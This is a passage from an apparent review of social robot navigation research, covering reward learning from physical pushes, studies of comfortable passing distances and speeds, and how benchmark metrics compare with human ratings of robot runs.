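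In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) compared robots controlled by the social force model with one that a person steered remotely. They adapted the model to a robot that can't move sideways, and also built a version based on projected time to collision, the distance to a person divided by the rate at which that distance is shrinking. Pedestrians rated the time-to-collision version as more comfortable than the ordinary one, although it made the robot slower. They rated the remotely steered robot above both, apparently because it moved more smoothly.

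This somewhat supports learning from a human driver, as Kim and Pineau did. It is weaker evidence against human-like movement in general, because a few social-force equations leave out much of how people walk.

### A push as a demonstration

Robots usually treat a push as a disturbance and then resume what they were doing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, who worked with a robot arm, argued that a push also contains information about how the person wants the robot to do its task. Kollmitz, Koller and colleagues applied the idea to a mobile robot called Canny in *Learning Human-Aware Robot Navigation from Physical Interaction via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

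Canny's outer shell rests on a sensor that measures the direction and strength of a push. The robot adds a velocity in proportion to the force F:

actual velocity = planned velocity + k · F

where k sets how readily it gives way. If someone pushes the robot aside as it passes, the path that it ends up taking becomes the demonstration.

Kollmitz (2021), in *Perception and Learning for Mobile Robots in Populated Environments*, describes the learning in detail. The floor is a grid, and the reward contains four unknown numbers. One is a penalty for each metre travelled. Another penalises the squared distance from the shortest route, which influences how early the robot moves over. The last two, a and s, describe a penalty for being at distance d from a person:

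a · exp(−s·d²)

Here a is the height of the penalty, and a larger s makes it fade over a shorter distance.

The program fits these numbers with maximum entropy IRL. If s is 2 per square metre, a cell 0.4 m from the person has a closeness of 0.73, and a cell 0.8 m away has 0.28. If the model would send the robot through the nearer cell but the person pushes it through the farther one, the program raises a in response to the 0.45 difference in closeness. Since s is inside the exponential, it isn't an ordinary feature weight, so the program adjusts it the way deep IRL adjusts the weights of a network.

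### Thirteen people in a hallway

Thirteen people aged 21 to 63 took part, one at a time. Each stood in the middle of a hallway while Canny drove past twice at 0.4 m/s, starting slightly to one side of them and then slightly to the other. They pushed it onto the path they wanted it to take on its own. After these two passes, the program fitted the four numbers in under two minutes. Canny then made two more passes using the learned reward. The person could correct it again, and the program refitted the numbers to those two paths.

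The participants also steered Canny past themselves with a joystick. The program did not learn from these paths, which served as a comparison.

At the end, Canny drove past each person in three ways, in random order and without an explanation of how each path had been produced. Most people rated the learned path and a replay of their own joystick path as comfortable, but they rated plain obstacle avoidance very poorly. All of them thought the robot came too close with plain obstacle avoidance, and many complained that it showed much too late that it was going to avoid them.

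Plain obstacle avoidance includes no penalty for closeness to people, so this comparison can't show how much the pushing contributed. The program started from settings the researchers had found in simulation. If they had also tested those settings, they could have separated the benefit of learning from the benefit of having any personal-space penalty.

Pushing was an easy way to control the robot. Everyone could guide it by hand through an obstacle course in 25 seconds or less, while half of those with little joystick experience needed more than 30 seconds with the joystick. But three of the thirteen participants disliked controlling the robot by touch, and strangers in a station may be more reluctant to touch it than study volunteers.

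### When nobody pushes

Most people called the learned path comfortable, but many also rated it as rather too close. They said the same, to a lesser extent, of the joystick paths, which they had steered and approved themselves. Kollmitz suggests that people accept a smaller distance when they know they can intervene.

People also seem to put up with some discomfort before they push. A few participants didn't touch the robot during the second pair of passes, then rated the resulting path as too close. This creates a bias, because the program treats an uncorrected path as an example of what the person wants.

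Suppose someone would like the robot to stay 0.9 m away but pushes it only if it comes within 0.6 m. If the robot passes at 0.7 m, the person does nothing, and the program records 0.7 m as their preference. Further passes would reinforce the mistake. When someone doesn't push, it shows only that any discomfort was too small to make them act. A better method would infer a range of possible preferences, or ask for a rating as well.

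People also can't push a robot that is out of reach. Kollmitz doubts this explains the short distances here, since participants could step towards the robot, but it would matter in a wider space. All participants were standing still, and the reward has no representation of time, so Canny couldn't learn to wait for someone to get through a narrow gap.

### The walker's preference and the bystander's

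The bystander in the two-path example made no choice that the tracks could record. In Kollmitz and colleagues' experiment, the bystander chooses the path.

| Source of the data | Who makes the choice | What they weigh against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian tracks | The walker | Their own detour and their own space |
| Remote-controlled driving | The driver | The robot's progress and what they think others want |
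| Mall calibration | The person avoiding the robot | Their own detour and their distance from the robot |
| Pushing | The person being passed | The trouble of pushing and their distance from the robot |

Someone who pushes a robot away doesn't have to travel the extra distance themselves, as a walker who takes a wide path does, so the push can't show how much delay they would consider reasonable. IRL will still fit a ratio between the penalty for closeness and the penalty for distance travelled, but that ratio partly reflects how much trouble it is to push a robot. If the robot is carrying medicine, someone other than the person pushing it has to decide how much delay is acceptable.

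In the mall calibration, people were reacting to the actual robot, but they were choosing their own paths, not the robot's. The distance someone keeps when stepping around a robot may differ from the distance they would like it to keep when it goes around them.

### Distances measured with robots

Researchers can also send a robot past people at set distances, ask how they felt, and put the answers directly into the robot's cost function. This can test whether the distances people keep from each other also apply to robots. *How much distance do humans keep toward robots* (Leichtmann and Nitsch, 2020) reviewed the experiments on personal space around robots and combined results in a meta-analysis. Leichtmann and Nitsch had to estimate some values from published graphs or ask for them by email.

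The review also found a lack of research on the influence of context. Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues addressed this in *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* by varying room size and how much people had to keep in mind. Results from individual experiments on robots approaching people can differ too widely for an average to describe each group well. Neggers and colleagues cite trials in which about 40% of participants accepted a robot closer than 0.45 m, and another trial in which older people stopped a small humanoid 1.6 to 1.8 m away.

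A robot that approaches someone to talk also has a different purpose from one that is only passing. In their own experiments, Neggers and colleagues had robots pass people who were standing still, at 0.35 m/s. Twenty people rated a humanoid and 21 others rated an industrial robot. The researchers described comfort on a scale from 1 to 7 with the curve

comfort = 1 + a · (1 − exp(−d²/2w²))

where d is the closest distance between the centres of the robot and the person, and a and w are fitted separately for each side. These are values from the fitted curves:

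| Closest distance | Humanoid, in front | Humanoid, behind | Industrial robot, in front | Industrial robot, behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | 5.7 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 m | 6.6 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

No single circle around a person fits these ratings. The curves are also unreliable far beyond the tested distances. The one for a humanoid passing behind never rises above 4.9, which would imply that a robot 5 m behind someone still bothers them.

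The Eindhoven group then tested people who were walking. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (2022), 32 people met a humanoid coming the other way at 0.35 m/s. Average comfort rose from 4.1 at a passing distance of 0.5 m to 6.7 at 1.1 m, with little improvement beyond 0.9 m. It reached 6 at about 0.8 m, which left a gap of roughly 36 cm between the person and the robot. Earlier research cited in the paper found that pedestrians aim for about 0.8 m when they pass one another, so the same distance seems to apply to robots in this situation.

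But the choice of 6 as a good enough rating was arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges. The ratings also depended on the order of the passes. People rated the same set of distances 5.6 on average when each pass was closer than the last, and 6.2 when each was further away.

### Faster robots need more room

A robot on a pavement would usually travel faster than 0.35 m/s. In the second Eindhoven experiment, which analysed data from 21 participants, an industrial robot passed people at up to 1.7 m/s. Comfort generally fell as speed rose. People were also less comfortable when the robot overtook them than when they met it head-on, with average comfort ratings of 4.6 and 5.5. The overtaking rating is harder to interpret because the corridor was short and the robot sometimes failed to get past, so people were partly rating a robot that followed just behind them.

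Speed mattered in a wider hallway too. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 people walk towards a robot that a hidden operator steered past them. Average comfort, rated from 1 to 5, was 4.0 at 1.4 m/s and 3.6 at 2.8 m/s. Each person experienced only one speed, so differences between the two groups could account for some of the gap. Comfort rose sharply at a distance of around 0.5 m and levelled off at larger distances.

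Song, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *No Need for Speed?*, measured how near people would let a robot come before they moved. A delivery robot drove straight at 26 people, who stood beside an open door and stepped through it when they felt uncomfortable or unsafe. In metres, and with the speed in metres per second, their average distance was about

0.93 + 1.2 × speed

or roughly a metre plus the distance the robot travels in 1.2 seconds. At 1.3 m/s, people stepped aside when the robot was 2.4 m away. When they watched videos instead, they pressed a button at 6.4 m. The videos came from a camera that was moving towards the robot, which may explain part of the difference, but a robot programmed with the video distances would probably react far earlier than it needs to.

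These findings conflict with the Freiburg model's closeness feature, which halves when the relative speed doubles. In the hallway trials by Jafari and colleagues, the measure most closely related to comfort was the lowest projected time to collision, which for a straight pass is

2 × gap / relative speed

By this measure, doubling the speed is as bad as halving the gap. The Freiburg weights came from recordings of pedestrians, who all walk at similar speeds, so the recordings contained little that the program could use to correct the feature.

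Canny's learned reward has a similar problem because it doesn't include speed. All of Canny's demonstrations took place at 0.4 m/s, so a robot using the same settings at walking pace would probably pass too close. The reward's personal-space penalty has the same bell shape as Neggers and colleagues' comfort curve, and a width w of 0.44 m corresponds to an s of about 2.6 per square metre. An engineer could use their ratings to set the initial penalty and let people adjust it by pushing the robot. The curve and the reward aren't exactly equivalent, though, because the curve depends only on the closest point and the reward adds up a penalty in every cell.

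## Surveys compared with metrics: do the numbers match what people report?

Neggers and colleagues set the distance of each pass and asked people to rate it. On an ordinary run, distance, speed and direction all change together. Benchmarks turn them into scores, which researchers have seldom compared with people's opinions. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella and colleagues, at universities in Turin and Seville, calculated eleven common metrics for 24 runs of a real robot and asked 70 people to rate the same runs.

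### Twenty-four runs and seventy viewers

The robot was a Jackal, a small wheeled platform with a top speed of 0.6 m/s in these tests. It drove in a laboratory area of 4 by 5 m, where motion-capture cameras recorded everyone's position. In two of the eight scenarios, it met one person in a corridor or tried to overtake them. In three others, two or three people crossed its path. The last three involved a blind turn into a narrow passage, a room with one person standing and two walking, and a curious person who kept getting in the robot's way. The researchers ran each scenario three times and changed the controller or its settings so that some runs would be better than others.

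They turned the recordings into top-down animations at natural speed and put them in a questionnaire. The viewers came from Italy, Spain and France. About half of them said they knew little about robotics, and about 30% said they knew a lot. They rated the runs from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

- unobtrusiveness, or moving around without people noticing
- friendliness, or how little the robot disturbed people
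- smoothness
- avoidance foresight, or adjusting early enough to prevent a collision

None of these is comfort. Friendliness comes closest, but the viewers were judging how much the robot disturbed somebody else.

Four of the eleven metrics describe ordinary navigation: time to the goal, path length, average speed and total change in heading. The other seven are total social work, social work per second, average distance to the closest person, and the share of time spent in each of Hall's four zones.

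### Sorting the runs twice

If the metrics measure what viewers respond to, runs with similar metrics should have similar ratings. Trepella and colleagues tested this with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items. They sorted the 24 runs into two groups by their ratings, then again by their metrics.

They compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how often two sortings agree on whether a pair of runs belongs in the same group, corrected for agreement expected by chance. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

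With all eleven metrics, the index was −0.04, so the agreement was no better than chance. The researchers then tried every possible combination of metrics, 2,047 in all. These were among the best:

| Metrics | Agreement with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Average speed, social work per second, average distance, time in intimate zone, time in personal zone | 0.54 |
| Average speed, average distance, time in social zone | 0.42 |
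| Time to goal, path length, average speed, social work per second, time in intimate zone, time in personal zone | 0.42 |

If the groups are nearly equal in size, an index of 0.54 means that 21 of the 24 runs landed in matching groups. A random sorting would do that well about once in 1,550 attempts, and Trepella and colleagues tried 2,047 combinations. The combinations overlap, so they don't amount to 2,047 separate attempts, but luck could still have contributed a good deal to the best result. The researchers didn't test the winning combination on new runs.

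The way they scaled the data may also have hidden some agreement. Within each scenario, they scored the run with the best value of a metric as 1 and the other two lower, but they only divided the ratings by 5. If viewers disliked all three runs in the narrow passage, all three would have low ratings, yet one would still score 1 for distance.

### Which metrics followed the ratings

The researchers also compared each metric with each rating, using two rank correlations. Spearman's coefficient compares the order of the runs on the metric with their order on the rating, and ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's coefficient measures how often the metric and the rating put a pair of runs in the same order.

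A relationship counted only if it was statistically significant and had a strength above 0.4 on Spearman's coefficient and 0.25 on Kendall's. These are modest requirements. A Kendall coefficient of 0.25 means that the metric and the rating put about 62.5% of pairs in the same order, compared with about 50% by chance. The analysis also covered 44 combinations of metric and rating, so about two would reach the usual 5% significance level by chance.

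Average distance and time in Hall's zones were related to unobtrusiveness, friendliness and foresight. The robot's average speed was related only to foresight. Smoothness was related only to the time the robot took to reach its goal. The researchers had expected the total change of heading to be more closely related to smoothness than it was.

Social work didn't match any single rating. This also surprised the researchers, because the metric combines distance, speed and direction. These ratings therefore don't support the metric's assumption that the model's forces reflect discomfort, although a sample of 24 runs could easily miss a moderate relationship.

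Trepella and colleagues averaged the metrics into one score per run. With all eleven metrics, the three runs of a scenario scored nearly the same, while the ratings clearly separated the best run from the worst in most scenarios. The score did better with only five metrics, but the researchers had picked these using the same runs: time to the goal, average speed, average distance, and time in the intimate and social zones.

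Even these five did poorly in some of the crowded scenarios, where the robot behaved well for part of a run and badly for the rest. Viewers judged such runs severely, but an average can score them well. For example, a robot that stays 1.5 m from people for 18 seconds and then passes someone at 0.2 m for 2 seconds has an average distance of 1.37 m, which is higher than that of a robot that stays 1.2 m away throughout.

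### A larger set of ratings

Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, collected far more ratings, mostly of simulated runs. Viewers watched top-down videos, read what the robot's errand was, and moved a slider between "extremely bad" and "extremely good". After checking the quality of the answers, the researchers had 4,402 rated runs. The table shows Spearman's correlation coefficient between some common metrics and the ratings, for runs set aside for testing.

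| Metric | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Share of time within 0.4 m of a person | −0.42 |
| Share of time within 0.6 m | −0.34 |
| Share of time within 0.8 m | −0.25 |
| Minimum distance to a person | 0.40 |
| Collisions with people | −0.37 |
| Minimum time to collision | 0.31 |
| Reaching the goal | 0.28 |
| Directness of the path | 0.05 |
| Total change of heading | 0.04 |

In these results, as in the Turin and Seville study, closeness is moderately related to people's opinions, and the total change of heading is almost unrelated to them. The relationship with closeness weakens as the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8 m, which fits the comfort curves from Eindhoven and elsewhere that level off with distance.

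Minimum distance has a Spearman coefficient of 0.40, but its Pearson coefficient, which measures how well a straight line fits, is 0.01. So runs with more distance tended to have higher ratings, but the ratings didn't rise by a steady amount per metre. If comfort follows the same pattern, a reward with plain distance as a feature would represent it badly, and one whose penalty fades with distance, like Canny's, would do better.

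Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the robot's movement, the usual metrics and a description of the errand. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.68 with the ratings, well above that of any single metric. However, the researchers kept only 22 of their 49 raters. They excluded people who gave incomplete or inconsistent answers, as well as some whose scores differed too much from the average. Some in this last group may have been careless, but others may have had different tastes, and robots will also encounter people like them.

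### Ratings from people in the room

In RESONATE, thirty volunteers who had shared the room with the robot rated its safety, friendliness, naturalness (how smoothly it moved) and foresight from 1 to 5. Trepella and colleagues used the same laboratory, type of robot and eight scenarios, but tested eight controllers five times in each scenario, for a total of 320 runs. The volunteers didn't know which controller was driving.

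Six of the eight controllers used one of two planners, the dynamic window approach or MPPI, which samples many possible movements and combines the best of them. Each planner ran with no social cost, with a bell-shaped cost around people, and with a cost based on social work. The other two controllers, ORCA and the social force model, steered the robot directly.

None of these controllers used a reward learned through IRL, so the ratings can't show whether people prefer controllers that do. The researchers had also planned to include reinforcement learning, but most of the policies trained with social costs generalised poorly to the real world. One popular policy made a decision only every two seconds on the robot's computer, while the other controllers made 20 a second. At full speed, the robot would have travelled 1.2 m between decisions.

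The robot failed to reach its goal in 42 runs and hit a person in seven of them. The ratings include all 42 of these runs. With five runs for each combination, only one difference in ratings was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so most of the rankings could change if someone repeated the experiment.

Trepella and colleagues report that average distance and perceived safety were strongly correlated in two scenarios, the corridor encounter and the first crossing. Their published averages allow the same comparison in the other scenarios where people rated safety. Ranking the eight controllers on both measures gives these Spearman coefficients:

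| Scenario | Distance and perceived safety |
|---|---|
| Meeting in a corridor | 0.81 |
| Overtaking | 0.41 |
| Two people crossing from the same side | 0.79 |
| Two people crossing from opposite sides | −0.42 |
| Three people crossing | 0.57 |
| Narrow turn | 0.52 |
| Room with one person standing and two walking | 0.24 |

With only eight controllers, a correlation coefficient has to reach about 0.74 to be significant, and it does so only in the two scenarios that the researchers highlighted. Most of the other coefficients have the same sign. The exception is the crossing from opposite sides, where MPPI with the bell-shaped cost kept the greatest distance, 0.94 m, but had the lowest safety rating, 1.9. ORCA kept the smallest distance, 0.64 m, and was rated 3.7.

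In the last scenario, most of the disagreement comes from one controller, the social force model. It kept the greatest distance but had the lowest safety rating, and it reached the goal in only two of five runs. Without this controller, the coefficient would be 0.86. People may well have felt less safe because they could see the robot having trouble, however far away it was.

### Robots that stop and stutter

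The narrow turn shows more clearly that distance alone does not explain people's ratings. The dynamic window planner with the social-work cost kept 0.83 m from people on average, more than any other controller. But it tended to stop halfway round the corner just as a pedestrian appeared, and it failed in four of its five runs. Its average naturalness rating was 1.0, the lowest possible, and its overall rating was 2.4. Plain MPPI kept only 0.50 m away and had the highest overall rating, 3.9, although it failed twice. The difference in naturalness between these two controllers is part of the only significant result in the ratings.

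A robot that stops in a narrow passage may keep its distance from pedestrians but still block their way. This may also explain the low ratings for stopping in *Look Further*.

The first crossing suggests why the total change of heading is such a poor guide to smoothness:

| Controller | Total change of heading | Time to goal | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPPI | 3.6 rad | 10.7 s | 2.9 |
| ORCA | 13.4 rad | 14.7 s | 2.5 |
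| Dynamic window with social work | 3.4 rad | 22.6 s | 1.3 |

The last controller turned about a quarter as much as ORCA but was rated much less natural, because it kept stuttering. The heading metric measures only turning, so stopping and starting in a straight line doesn't affect it. Stuttering also slows the robot, which may be why time to the goal was the only metric related to smoothness in the earlier survey. A measure of acceleration, such as the one Kuderer used on the Freiburg wheelchair, might detect stuttering directly.

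Safety and smoothness can also conflict. That stuttering controller had the highest safety rating in the first crossing, 4.1. An engineer who combined the two ratings into one score would have to decide how much jerkiness people should put up with to feel safer.

The sample and setting limit how far these findings apply. The volunteers were between 20 and 40 years old, about three-quarters were men, and most had some familiarity with robots. Each wore a marker frame around the neck in a room the size of a large bedroom. Their visits were short, so their ratings partly reflect novelty. People who met the robot every day might become more relaxed about it or more irritated by it.

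### Taking part and watching

The viewers and the participants gave broadly similar results. In both studies, distance was related to some of the ratings, social work had no consistent relationship with them, and the heading metric was a poor guide to smoothness. But the two groups rated different runs and answered partly different questions, so we can't tell from their scores how much being in the room affects the ratings. Someone watching from above can see the whole room, including a robot about to come round a corner, while a participant may not see the robot until it arrives but can hear it and judge how heavy it is.

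*Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot* (Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues, 2024) compared people who interacted with a robot with people who watched videos of the interaction. Forty people wore chest cameras while they followed a robot around a laboratory and then helped it inspect pictures. Forty others watched the recordings. Another 80 people either did the same tasks in a simulator or watched videos of somebody doing them there.

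Viewers were slightly more favourable to the real robot than the participants who encountered it in the laboratory. After following the robot, participants rated its competence at 4.65 out of 7, while viewers of the same encounters rated it at 5.05. In the picture task, participants rated their discomfort with the robot at 2.06 and viewers at 1.71, a difference just short of significance. With simulated video of the following task, viewers reported more discomfort than people in the real laboratory, at 2.47 compared with 2.17, but this difference was also just short of significance.

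These gaps are small and may come partly from recruitment, since laboratory participants responded to flyers and word of mouth while everyone else joined online. Video ratings may therefore be good enough to tell a clearly bad planner from a good one, but they are riskier to use for exact distances. In Song and colleagues' doorway experiment, distances were far longer on video than in person.

### Better predictions without happier people

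In their block-building study, Stratton and colleagues asked whether a smaller displacement error leads to better navigation and happier people. They ran the same experiment in Michigan, with a slender 25 kg robot, and in Toulouse, with a bulky 227 kg one. People and robot shared a workspace 3.5 m square. The robot moved at up to 0.3 m/s and used the same controller throughout. Only the way it predicted people's movements changed.

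One version ignored people completely. The others had these average displacement errors:

| Prediction | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| People keep their current velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Neural network | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Cooperative planner | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

Assuming that people move at constant velocity gave more accurate predictions at both sites than the neural network, which was trained on UCY recordings of a shopping street. People who keep turning between tables to stack blocks move differently from shoppers, so this result is a reason to be cautious about using a model in a place very different from where its training tracks were recorded.

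When prediction was more accurate, participants moved more smoothly but finished fewer parts of their task per second. Smaller prediction errors went with more direct paths in Michigan and less direct paths in Toulouse. Prediction error had no significant relationship with reported discomfort or with any of the six kinds of workload in the questionnaire, such as mental demand, effort and frustration.

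Lower productivity may partly explain the accurate prediction, rather than the other way around. Someone waiting for the robot to move is easy to predict, moves very smoothly and gets nothing done. Blocking people could therefore reduce the displacement error.

Stratton and colleagues give another reason why displacement error is a weak guide. Suppose one forecast puts a person half a metre ahead of where they will be, and another puts them half a metre behind. Both have the same displacement error, but the second could lead the robot to cross in front when there isn't time, blocking the person's way. When the researchers grouped predictions with nearly equal displacement errors, the mistakes in speed and direction still varied widely within each group.

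Participants accelerated least around the version that ignored people, and the team of people and robot got more done with it than with the neural network or the cooperative planner. One person said it seemed more predictable. But people reported more discomfort with it than with the neural network. A benchmark that measured non-disruption by how smoothly people moved would have ranked this version first, even though it couldn't detect them.

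The two sites show a similar contradiction. People in Michigan moved more smoothly and directly than those in Toulouse and got more done, but they reported more discomfort. The smaller robot was easy to reach around and sometimes got stuck beside a table that somebody needed. Since the robots, countries and ages all differed, the study can't show which of these mattered most.

Efficient driving also had drawbacks for people. At both sites, they walked faster when the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse, they reported more discomfort when the robot moved faster and more directly. Stratton and colleagues balanced the order of the five versions, so the novelty of the robot shouldn't have favoured any of them. But each pair of participants worked around the robot for only about 17 minutes, which is too short to show how people would feel after working near it for a month.

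### Learning from judgments

Researchers can also train a robot's reward on judgments instead of inferring it from tracks. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SPLC*, trained one on 2,000 pairs of short simulated runs, but rules rather than people decided which run in each pair was better. A run without a collision beats one with a collision, and otherwise the run that makes more progress towards the goal wins. The strength of that preference starts at 0.7, where 0.5 means indifference, and entering someone's danger zone changes it by less than 0.1, so a run that stays out of danger zones still loses to one that gets further. The resulting robots reached their goals more often than robots trained on human labels, by between 1 and 28 percentage points depending on the learning algorithm. That comparison favours the rules, because it scored success, collisions and time, and nobody rated the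 robot in simulation or in the one real demonstration. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025), in *HALO*, used human answers, but from annotators looking at images from the robot's camera rather than from the people it was passing. The annotators said whether the robot could turn, speed up or slow down, and whether it was in danger or driving badly. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026) comes closer to people's opinions, with a model that predicts how competent a robot seems and suggests behaviour that would seem more competent, but seeming competent isn't the same as making people comfortable. RESONATE's ratings come from people who shared a room with the robot, and its researchers have published them along with the tracks from all 320 runs. Anyone could now fit a reward to both, although it would rest on the opinions of thirty people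 in one laboratory.
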